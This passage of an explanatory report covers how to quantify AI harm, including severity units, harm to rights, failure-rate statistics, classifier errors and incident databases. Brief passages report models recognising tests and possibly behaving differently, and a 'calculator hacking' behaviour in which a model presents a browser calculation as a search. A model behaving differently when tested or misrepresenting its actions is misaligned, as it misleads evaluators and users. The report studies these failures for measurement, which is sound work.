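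The people exposed to a harm may not be the people who use the system. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores job applicants. The human resources department uses the model, but the applicants bear the risk of unfair rejection. An estimate per user would divide the harm by the number of departments, so it wouldn't measure the risk to each applicant. The paper also distinguishes exposure from vulnerability, which is how susceptible the exposed people are to harm. An applicant's ethnicity is a vulnerability in this example because mistakes in the training data can make the model treat some ethnic groups worse.

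In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission proposed to track serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights in absolute terms, as a share of the AI applications in use, and as a share of the citizens concerned. These indicators can move in opposite directions. If breaches rise from 100 to 150 while the number of applications triples, the number of breaches per application halves, so a typical application has become safer even though society is suffering more harm.

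A longer period gives more time for harm to occur. If nothing else changes, the chatbot's 100 expected injuries a year become 500 over five years, and a user's risk rises to about 1 in 2,000. Some harms appear late, as when a criminal uses a stolen medical record three years after the leak. The analyst therefore has to state both how long the system is in use and how long afterwards harms still count.

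The choice of baseline can change the answer even more. Suppose 70 of the million users would have injured themselves anyway, by following advice they found with a search engine. The chatbot's marginal risk is then 30 injuries a year, not 100. The same difficulty arises in the Commission's assessment. The Commission calculated the AI Act's costs to businesses against a baseline with no new national laws on AI. But it also expected that without the Act, member states would probably pass their own laws, which could cost businesses as much or more. Against that baseline, the Act's marginal cost could be zero or negative.

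A usable definition of the chatbot's harm might be the number of people in the EU who need hospital treatment within 12 months of following medical advice that the chatbot gave in 2027, minus the number of those same people who would have needed it if they had used a search engine. Some may object that this leaves out injuries that people treat at home, but its scope is clear and a later study can check the number.

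### Units of severity

Counting harms is enough only when they are similar, since "100 injuries" could mean 100 rashes or 100 deaths. To compare or add up different harms, the analyst needs a common unit.

| Unit | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Stolen funds, treatment, repairs, lost wages | Suffering and lost freedom, unless someone sets a price for them; how much the same sum matters to a poor person |
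| Deaths | The gravest harm to a person, in a form that others can usually verify | Every harm that does not kill; the victim's age |
| Healthy life-years lost | Death and illness together, including how long the illness lasts | Financial loss, privacy, fairness, political freedom |
| Ranked scale | Any kind of harm, including violations of rights | How much worse one level is than the next |

Even where a price exists, it may not match the loss. Gasiola and colleagues point out that property can be worth more to its owner than its market value.

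#### The value of a statistical life

To include deaths in a total in euros, economists use the value of a statistical life. They derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay €50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay €5 million, and on average this would save one life among them. The value of a statistical life is therefore

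€50 ÷ (1/100,000) = €5 million

The €5 million figure describes how people trade money against small risks, before anyone knows who will die. Economists estimate it from surveys and from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. It does not mean that anyone would agree to die for that sum, or that a court should award it to a family. Richer people can pay more for safety, so figures based on individual income would value their lives more highly. An analyst can avoid this by using the same figure for everyone.

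#### The disability-adjusted life-year

Health researchers use the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life, through early death or through illness:

DALYs = deaths × years of life lost per death + cases × disability weight × years of illness

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers set the weights largely by asking people to compare health states. A condition with a weight of 0.3 that lasts for two years adds 0.6 DALYs per case.

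An early death counts for more in DALYs than a death in old age because a young person has more years to lose. People disagree about whether this is fair. Critics also object that disability weights treat a year of a disabled person's life as worth less than a year of anyone else's.

#### One set of harms, two orders

The choice between these units can change which harm looks worst. Suppose an AI system causes three kinds of harm in a year. Two people die, each losing ten years of healthy life. Another 100 people have depression for a year, with a disability weight of 0.3, at a cost of €10,000 each in treatment and lost wages. A further 1,000 people lose €5,000 each to fraud. The money column uses €5 million as the value of a statistical life.

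| Harm | In money | In DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Two deaths | 2 × €5 million = €10 million | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| 100 cases of depression | 100 × €10,000 = €1 million | 100 × 0.3 × 1 = 30 |
| 1,000 cases of fraud | 1,000 × €5,000 = €5 million | 0 |

The deaths are the worst of the three harms when measured in money, followed by the fraud and then the depression. Measuring in DALYs puts the depression first and the deaths second, and leaves out the fraud. A company that can fund only one safeguard would choose a different one depending on the unit.

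Even when every harm is expressed in money, the ranking depends on the pricing method. Some analysts put a price on each healthy life-year instead of on each death. At €100,000 per year, the deaths come to €2 million and the depression to €4 million, including the treatment costs and wages. The fraud is now the worst harm, at €5 million.

These results differ because they rest on different value judgements. The value of a statistical life counts a death at 80 the same as a death at 20, and the money column leaves out the experience of being depressed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* makes the similar point that people may set quite different limits on the risks they accept if they measure impact on quality of life instead of lives lost. An analyst should therefore publish the original quantities (here two deaths, 100 person-years of depression and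 €5 million in stolen money) before converting them, so that readers who disagree with the weights can redo the calculation.

Scores from 0 to 10 hide judgements about how much worse one harm is than another. Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate a common method in which an assessor, or a person affected, scores a loss from 0 to 10 and multiplies the score by the probability of the loss. They give misinformation an 8 and discrimination a 10. If an analyst treats these scores as amounts, five cases of misinformation are exactly as bad as four cases of discrimination, which few assessors would say outright or could defend.

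### Can anyone measure harm to a right?

Harms to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination, are hard to express in most of these units. Yet the AI Act applies its definition of risk to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. According to Gasiola and colleagues, neither the Commission's impact assessment nor its later guidelines included a method for calculating such a risk.

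The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that compliance would cost between €100 million and €500 million by 2025, but it gives no figure for the benefit to citizens. It says only that the preferred option "will mitigate risks to their safety and fundamental rights". Gasiola and colleagues report that the Commission believed the impact on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

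Some legal scholars go further and argue that measuring a right is a contradiction. Malgieri and Santos (2025) explain why in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*. Risks come in degrees, but lawyers traditionally treat a right as either respected or violated. Rights protect human dignity by marking moral boundaries, so treating them as assets that lose value misunderstands their purpose. In practice, analysts who insist on numbers also tend to measure financial and medical losses because those are easiest to measure. This implies that other violations don't matter, such as an employer secretly reading a worker's messages, which may not harm the worker's finances or health.

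Malgieri and Santos still think that measurement is possible if analysts measure the interference with a right rather than the right itself. An interference can be slight or serious, even though a right is either violated or not. They compare staring at someone in a crowd, filming them there, filming them in their living room through an open window, and filming them on the toilet. Each interferes with private life more than the one before, regardless of which ones a judge would consider violations. The EU's Court of Justice used the same idea in a 2020 judgment on the retention of communications data, when it called for "measuring the seriousness of the interference" and weighing it against the public interest.

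Malgieri and Santos also discuss what should count towards the severity of an interference. Other scholars had proposed scale (how many people it affects), magnitude (reading five years of diaries compared with one private letter) and culpability (whether someone did it on purpose). Malgieri and Santos reject culpability because intent matters for the punishment but does not make the interference itself more severe.

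Severity also depends on whether an interference can be undone. The AI Act does not allow harm to health, safety or fundamental rights to be treated as easily reversible. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, finds this too rigid because some impacts on rights can be reversed. An office that wrongly refuses someone a benefit can pay it a week later, but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again. Giving both the same severity level hides this difference.

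#### Damages as a measure

Gasiola and colleagues reply to the charge of contradiction by noting that courts have already put sums of money on harm to life, personal integrity and data protection. Their example is *Bindl v Commission*, decided in January 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025), a man in Germany used a "Sign in with Facebook" link to register for an event through a Commission website. The link sent his IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, to Meta in the United States without the safeguards that EU law required. The court ordered the Commission to pay him €400 because the transfer had left him in "some uncertainty" about what was happening to his data.

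The case shows that a court can put a sum on a loss that is neither financial nor medical. It is weaker evidence that €400 measures the loss, because the man had asked for exactly that amount. The court dismissed his separate €800 claim for an infringement of his right of access to information because it found no damage. Digital Policy Alert's online tracker entry *Lawsuit against European Commission for alleged personal data transfers to third countries* lists the case as under appeal.

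Courts award more for graver harm. *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes an October 2025 judgment about a press release in which the EU's anti-fraud office made a scientist identifiable and suggested that she was guilty. She received €50,000, or 125 times the award in *Bindl*. But the sum also covered damage to her reputation, the withdrawal of a professorship offer and medically documented effects on her health, so it does not isolate the value of the right. The firm adds that courts assess damages against EU institutions on grounds of equity, and have sometimes awarded a symbolic €1. An analyst who used such awards to measure severity would have to accept that one case like the scientist's is as bad as 125 unlawful transfers of an IP address.

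Damages awards can be more useful for checking whether a decision is plausible. The AI Act's estimated compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million equal the damages for 250,000 to 1.25 million breaches like the one in *Bindl*, at €400 each. Someone who thinks the Act would prevent far more breaches than that has a reason to support it, even without an exact price for privacy, while someone who expects far fewer would need to point to graver breaches or other benefits to justify it.

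#### Comparing without a price

For rights that are hard to measure in money, such as free expression, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences by seriousness. Courts produce rankings when they decide, for example, that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. A researcher could collect many such decisions and work out how much weight the court gives to each right. Legislators also produce rankings, such as when they list the uses of AI that count as high-risk.

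The Commission's own assessment contains such a ranking, although the Commission could not put a monetary value on the right to non-discrimination. The example is recruitment software that would be profitable only if the provider did not have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission concluded that respect for non-discrimination prevails over the lost business in that case.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can compare interferences with rights, but a ranking is ordinal, so it does not show how much worse one interference is than another. It cannot show whether filming someone at home is worse than filming 1,000 people in a crowd. Court decisions are also hard to use as measurements of severity, because a court weighs how serious an interference is against the reasons for it. A company may win because it had a good reason, even though the interference was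 serious. Gasiola and colleagues propose adding a coarse scale to the rankings, and some of the scales they cite increase geometrically. Such a scale would put numbers on the differences between ranks, but someone would still have to justify those numbers.

They argue more convincingly that the law cannot avoid comparisons. Unless it regulates every AI system in the same way, someone has to decide which systems pose a greater risk to rights. An analyst can help, without assigning a monetary value to dignity, by stating how many people's rights are interfered with, in what way, for how long and whether the interference can be undone.

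### Reporting results by group

Even a well-defined total does not show who bears the harm. Suppose the medical chatbot's developer releases a new version, and the number of injured users falls from 100 to 80 a year. The table splits these injuries by age.

| Age group | Users | Injured, old version | Per 100,000 | Injured, new version | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 8 | 80 |
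| 18 to 64 | 900,000 | 63 | 7 | 18 | 2 |
| 65 and over | 90,000 | 27 | 30 | 54 | 60 |
| **All users** | **1,000,000** | **100** | **10** | **80** | **8** |

Total injuries fell by a fifth with the new version, but injuries among older users doubled, so it could be better for most people and still unacceptable. Each version needs both columns, the number of injuries and the rate, because the two can point to different groups. With the old version, users aged 18 to 64 suffered the most injuries, but under-18s had by far the highest rate, 14 times that of users aged 18 to 64.

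The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, can also be used to measure whether harm has become more concentrated. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) adapts it to records of AI incidents and extends it to cover several dimensions of harm at once. In its ordinary form, the index is 0 when everyone bears an equal share of the harm and approaches 1 when one person bears all of it. Calculated from the three age groups in the table, it rises from 0.28 for the old version to 0.68 for the new one.

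The index cannot replace the table, though. It would also be 0 if the chatbot injured every user equally badly. It does not show which group is worse off, because it would not change if two groups of the same size swapped their injuries.

Uncertainty intervals matter more for small groups than for large ones. Ten injuries among 10,000 young users give a rate of 100 per 100,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 50 to 180. Chance could easily explain the drop from ten injuries to eight, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the doubling among older users.

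The analyst should choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing people will find a group that looks badly off by chance. Groups may overlap. If a second table divides the same users by language, an injured 70-year-old appears in both tables, so adding them together would count that injury twice. Each group needs its own baseline, because a chatbot might reduce injuries among people who cannot easily see a doctor while increasing them among people who would otherwise have gone to one.

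If the system can hurt people who don't use it, they need a separate row, with a rate per person rather than per interaction. Some losses fall on the public as a whole and don't belong in any row. For example, if false reports written with AI make voters distrust an honest election, dividing the damage among individuals would make it look trivial. The analyst can report this damage separately, in a unit such as the share of voters who no longer trust the count.

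## Estimating how often harm occurs from tests and usage records

Tests of a model and records of how people use it give AI developers a lot of data for estimating how often a harm occurs, but neither source usually shows the harm itself. Suppose a man who is thinking about suicide talks to a chatbot. He is in difficulty whatever the chatbot replies. If it tells him how to hurt himself, it has produced a bad output. If he then hurts himself and would not have done so without the chatbot, the system has caused a harm.

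The number of bad outputs, the number of users in difficulty and the number of harms an AI system causes can be very different. For example, thousands of bad outputs may affect nobody, and a system may give good advice to millions of people in difficulty. Tests count bad outputs. Usage records can count both bad outputs and people in difficulty, but counting the harms caused also requires a baseline estimate of how much harm would have occurred without the system.

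### A failure rate and its interval

The simplest estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from the document that Anthropic published with Claude 2. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 test prompts, a rate of 1.2%. The 95% uncertainty interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. There would be a 2.5% chance of four or more failures if the true rate were 0.33%, and the same chance of four or fewer if it were 3.09%.

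Although Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, the figure counts prompts. The rate per response would better reflect what users receive, but readers can't calculate it from the published numbers.

The precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many failures the tests produce. When failures are rare, the standard error is roughly the failure rate divided by the square root of the number of failures, so getting it down to 10% of the rate takes about 100 failures. If the model fails once in 100,000 tries, that means about 10 million tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same calculation.

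### When every test passes

Suppose a chatbot passes all of its 10,000 tests. The observed failure rate is zero, but a chatbot that fails occasionally could have passed them all too. If each test has an independent chance p of failing, the probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

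p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Drug safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

For 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which still allows for 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, or 100 failures in a billion uses, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

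Public test sets are far smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that passes all of them could still fail once in 174 tries. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries would pass the whole set 59% of the time, while one that fails once in 100 would do so only about 0.5% of the time. Passing every prompt is therefore good evidence against frequent failures, provided the prompts are suitable, but weak evidence against rare ones.

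### A Bayesian estimate from the same tests

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate rather than a best guess. To get a best guess, a Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before seeing the results, and then updates it using the results. If k of n tests fail, a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives an average failure rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after updating. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this estimate as a common approach in safety engineering. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, produces an estimate of (k + ½)/(n + 1).

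The table applies these formulas to 10,000 tests without a failure. It also includes a case in which an analyst has seen 2 failures in 100,000 tests of an earlier version and considers those tests as relevant as the new ones.

| Method | Failure rate | Failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian, with results from the earlier version | 0.0018% | 18,000 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.005% | 50,000 |
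| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 0.03% | 300,000 |

The Bayesian analyst can also state an upper limit on the rate. With the uniform prior, the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.03%, the same figure as the rule of three. With the Jeffreys prior, the 95% limit is 0.019%.

Gasiola and colleagues point out that companies reporting the observed failure rate have an incentive to collect little data, because they can report zero risk if they observe no failures. The Jeffreys estimate removes this incentive. If no failures occur, it is 0.5% after 100 tests and 0.005% after 10,000, so a company has to test more to report a lower figure.

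The answer depends on the prior, which someone has to choose. One way to choose it, which *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes, is to ask the assessor for a few beliefs and use the most pessimistic prior that fits them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 and states no other belief. The most pessimistic prior then puts the rate at or just above 1 in 1,000, and no number of clean tests will bring the estimate below that. If the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults, confidence in future failure-free operation can grow towards certainty, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). But few people would believe that a language model has no faults.

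### Whether the tests resemble real use

These calculations apply to real use only if the tests resemble it. Suppose 1% of real uses are in a language that the tests omit, and the chatbot always fails in that language. It could pass all 10,000 tests and still fail in 1% of real uses, more than 30 times the upper bound calculated from those tests.

Failures can cluster around particular inputs. Kim and colleagues gave small language models about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems. For one problem, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have missed most of the model's failures on that problem.

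Tests also tend to resemble one another. If 10,000 prompts come in families of 25 similar prompts, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The tests then carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the rough upper bound rises from 0.03% to 0.1%. The person or program that checks the outputs can make mistakes, a problem that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also raises. If the checker misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

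Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most of the real queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts might still be closer to what attackers write, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

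A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI built tests from conversations that users had held with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad output. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from after its release. For forbidden self-harm content, they forecast 5.5 bad outputs per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 3.7. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its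 web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But they did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of bad output whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not fully match the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

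Sample size still limits how rare a failure researchers can reliably detect. With about 700,000 real replies to check after release, the researchers could count on noticing a new kind of failure only if it appeared in at least 0.003% of replies, or nearly 30,000 in a billion.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

To estimate how often rarer failures occur, researchers extrapolate from more common ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the fact that a language model's answers vary by chance, so the same query may produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In the paper, a query's elicitation probability is its chance of producing a given bad output. Researchers can often calculate this probability without observing the bad output, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. They can therefore measure how likely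 each test query was to produce a failure, even if none did.

The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard shapes for extreme values. If so, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the highest-scoring query's −ln p by the same factor.

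Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst query would then produce the bad output about once in 460 tries for 10,000 queries and about once in 60 for 100,000. The researchers fit their line to the ten highest scores, not just two points as in this example.

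The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The new method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

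In most of these experiments, the bad output was one exact sentence, so other wordings of the same instructions did not count. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key term, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend that far, but they have not tested it. They also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and attackers can make that assumption false by changing tactics. The method gives no uncertainty interval, although the line depends on only ten points.

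#### Successors in 2026

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model gives any harmful answer to a query, not just one exact sentence, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model to make harmful answers more common, then give each harmful answer a lower weight to correct for this. If 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely as it would be from the original, the estimated rate for the original is 100/500 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Estimating such a low rate by sampling the original model would usually take many thousands of answers. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside auditors often cannot use it.

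Their results also show that a single answer can reveal little. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers asked once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they asked 10,000 times. Rewording mattered even more. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. An estimate for one wording may therefore be almost useless for predicting what happens when thousands of people ask in their own words. Estimates for many wordings work better. The researchers could use 30% of a set of paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%.

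*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model does something rare, using only the model's replies. The researchers break the rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. At each stage, they generate new prompts similar to those that passed the previous stage. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and as few as 200 tests were enough for an estimate. But a computer assembles the prompts from a mathematical map of word fragments, and the researchers caution that their results are not estimates of how often people will see the behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses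 a similar series of steps to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

### Counting people in difficulty

Usage records avoid the problem of artificial prompts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed certain signs of distress. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company said at the time that it had 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the shares for psychosis or mania and for suicidal planning into numbers of people.

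| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The weekly figures also can't be converted into a yearly total without knowing how many people recur from week to week. With 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, the total for the year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to 62 million, if they were different people every week.

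These are estimates of how many people were in difficulty. Many may have been in difficulty before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have received help from it. The table also does not show how many got a bad reply. OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had chosen unusually difficult conversations for the test, so the other 9% cannot be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people got a bad reply each week. The company also estimated that recent changes had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies on this subject by 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself.

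In newer figures from Williams and colleagues, forbidden self-harm content appeared in 5.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 in real use and 3.7 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. These rates can't be used to work out how often messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent got a bad reply, because a user with no such thoughts can also receive forbidden content, for instance while writing a story. Dividing the GPT-5.4 rate by OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 50 in every 100,000 messages contained such signs, which gives about 7%, is also unreliable because the two figures come from different periods and use different definitions.

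### Classifier errors when cases are rare

Developers can't read the conversations of 800 million people, so they use classifiers, which are programs that flag conversations with certain signs. Even a very accurate classifier can give a misleading count when those signs are rare.

Suppose 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15%, are in difficulty. Suppose also that a classifier detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

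| | In difficulty | Not in difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | about 1,000 | about 2,200 |
| Not flagged | 300 | about 997,500 | about 997,800 |
| **All users** | **1,500** | **998,500** | **1,000,000** |

Although the classifier is right about 99.9% of users who are not in difficulty, they still make up nearly half of the users it flags. It flags 0.22% of all users, almost one and a half times the share who are actually in difficulty.

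An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a classifier with an 80% detection rate flags 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the estimated number of people in difficulty depends almost entirely on the classifier's false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | True share | People in difficulty |
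|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19% | 1.5 million |
| 0.05% | 0.13% | 1.0 million |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
| 0.15% | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures, and that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases. Its post does not give the rate of false alarms or of missed cases, so readers cannot correct the figures for these errors.

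Counts of bad outputs have the same weakness. If a checker wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless replies, false alarms would make up more than a quarter of the 3.7 bad outputs per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4. People also sometimes disagree about what counts as a bad output. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to users in distress, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

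A developer can estimate the number of false alarms by having clinicians review a sample of flagged users. Missed cases are much harder to count, because they are scattered among hundreds of millions of unflagged users. If clinicians read the conversations of 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged users and found nobody in difficulty, the rule of three would give an upper bound on missed cases of 0.1% of unflagged users, which is still about 800,000 people. To lower that bound to 80,000, they would have to read the conversations of 30,000 users without finding a case.

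## Using incident reports, lawsuits and insurance losses

Incident databases, court records and insurance claims are the closest thing AI has to accident statistics. They record losses, whereas tests and usage records show what an AI system did, and the analyst still has to work out who was hurt. But most losses never enter these sources, and those that do are not a random sample.

### How an event becomes an entry

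The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, gives each event a number and collects news reports about it. Anyone can submit a report. An event enters the database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and publishes a report about it, and someone then submits that report.

The definition of an incident is broad. The database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured the case of a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The system may have worked as its makers intended, so an analyst would include this case when counting misuse but not when counting only malfunctions.

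Entries can also arrive late. *AI Incident Roundup* lists 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025, some of them for events that had surfaced belatedly (Atherton, 2025). The same series lists 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026), but the 47% rise partly reflects how fast the editors worked. Late entries also make the most recent year look safer than it was.

Giudici and colleagues used a version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker with 1,498 incidents. Of these, 567 involved malicious actors, 314 involved failures or limitations of the AI system, and 243 involved discrimination or toxic content. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, all on ordinal scales. Public databases rarely if ever record what an incident cost in money.

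The table compares MIT's yearly counts with those of Stanford's AI Index. Hinton (2026) reports the MIT counts in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) includes the Stanford counts.

| Year | MIT | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 179 | 149 |
| 2024 | 307 | 233 |
| 2025 | 453 | 362 |

MIT's figures are 20% to 32% higher, though both series grew about two and a half times. Neither shows whether AI became more dangerous, because the share of cases recorded can change. Suppose AI harms 10,000 people in one year and 1% of the cases reach a database, which makes 100 entries. If AI harms 8,000 people the next year, but journalists' growing interest raises the share recorded to 2%, the database gains 160 entries, 60% more than the year before, even though 20% fewer people were harmed.

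### Dividing incidents by use

Even a complete count of incidents would have to be divided by a measure of AI use to give a rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply that measure. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about banned accounts and harmful content. Its usage index combines the numbers of users, messages and tokens (the word fragments that models process) with business spending on AI models. Both indexes are set to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

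The size of the fall depends heavily on what the researchers divide by what.

| Incidents | Use | Period | Change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | Business spending on AI models | 2023 to 2025 | −91% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on AI models | 2023 to 2025 | −88% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | Daily messages to ChatGPT | 2024 to 2025 | −12.5% |

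Some of these series reflect company behavior more than harm. A company that spends more on detection finds more violations, and many of the accounts it bans have not yet hurt anyone. Trout and colleagues excluded the bulk removal OpenAI made when it withdrew a feature called "discoverable links". If included, it would have made up over 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024.

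Press coverage distorts the count in two directions. Public interest in AI produces more stories, but single mistakes stop being news as AI becomes routine. Trout and colleagues suspect the second effect is much larger. If they are right, it could explain the whole decline in recorded incidents per use. If the share of incidents that reach the press fell from 10% to 2%, the ratio would fall by 80% with no change in safety. The researchers recalculated the ratio without one or two of their data series and found a clear decline in 44 of 45 combinations, but this check can't detect a bias that most of the series share. They call their result directional and not definitive. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the lead author's employer, which would benefit if AI proved insurable.

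### What lawsuits add

Lawsuit records include named parties, dates and sometimes sums of money, but they need cleaning. Trout and colleagues started with 415 cases from a George Washington University database and found four recorded twice, including a defamation claim against OpenAI that appeared once for a state court and once for a federal one. A keyword search for generative AI and related technology left 173 cases from 2023 to 2025. Yet they also cite a figure of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. The percentage is so high mostly because there were few such lawsuits in 2021.

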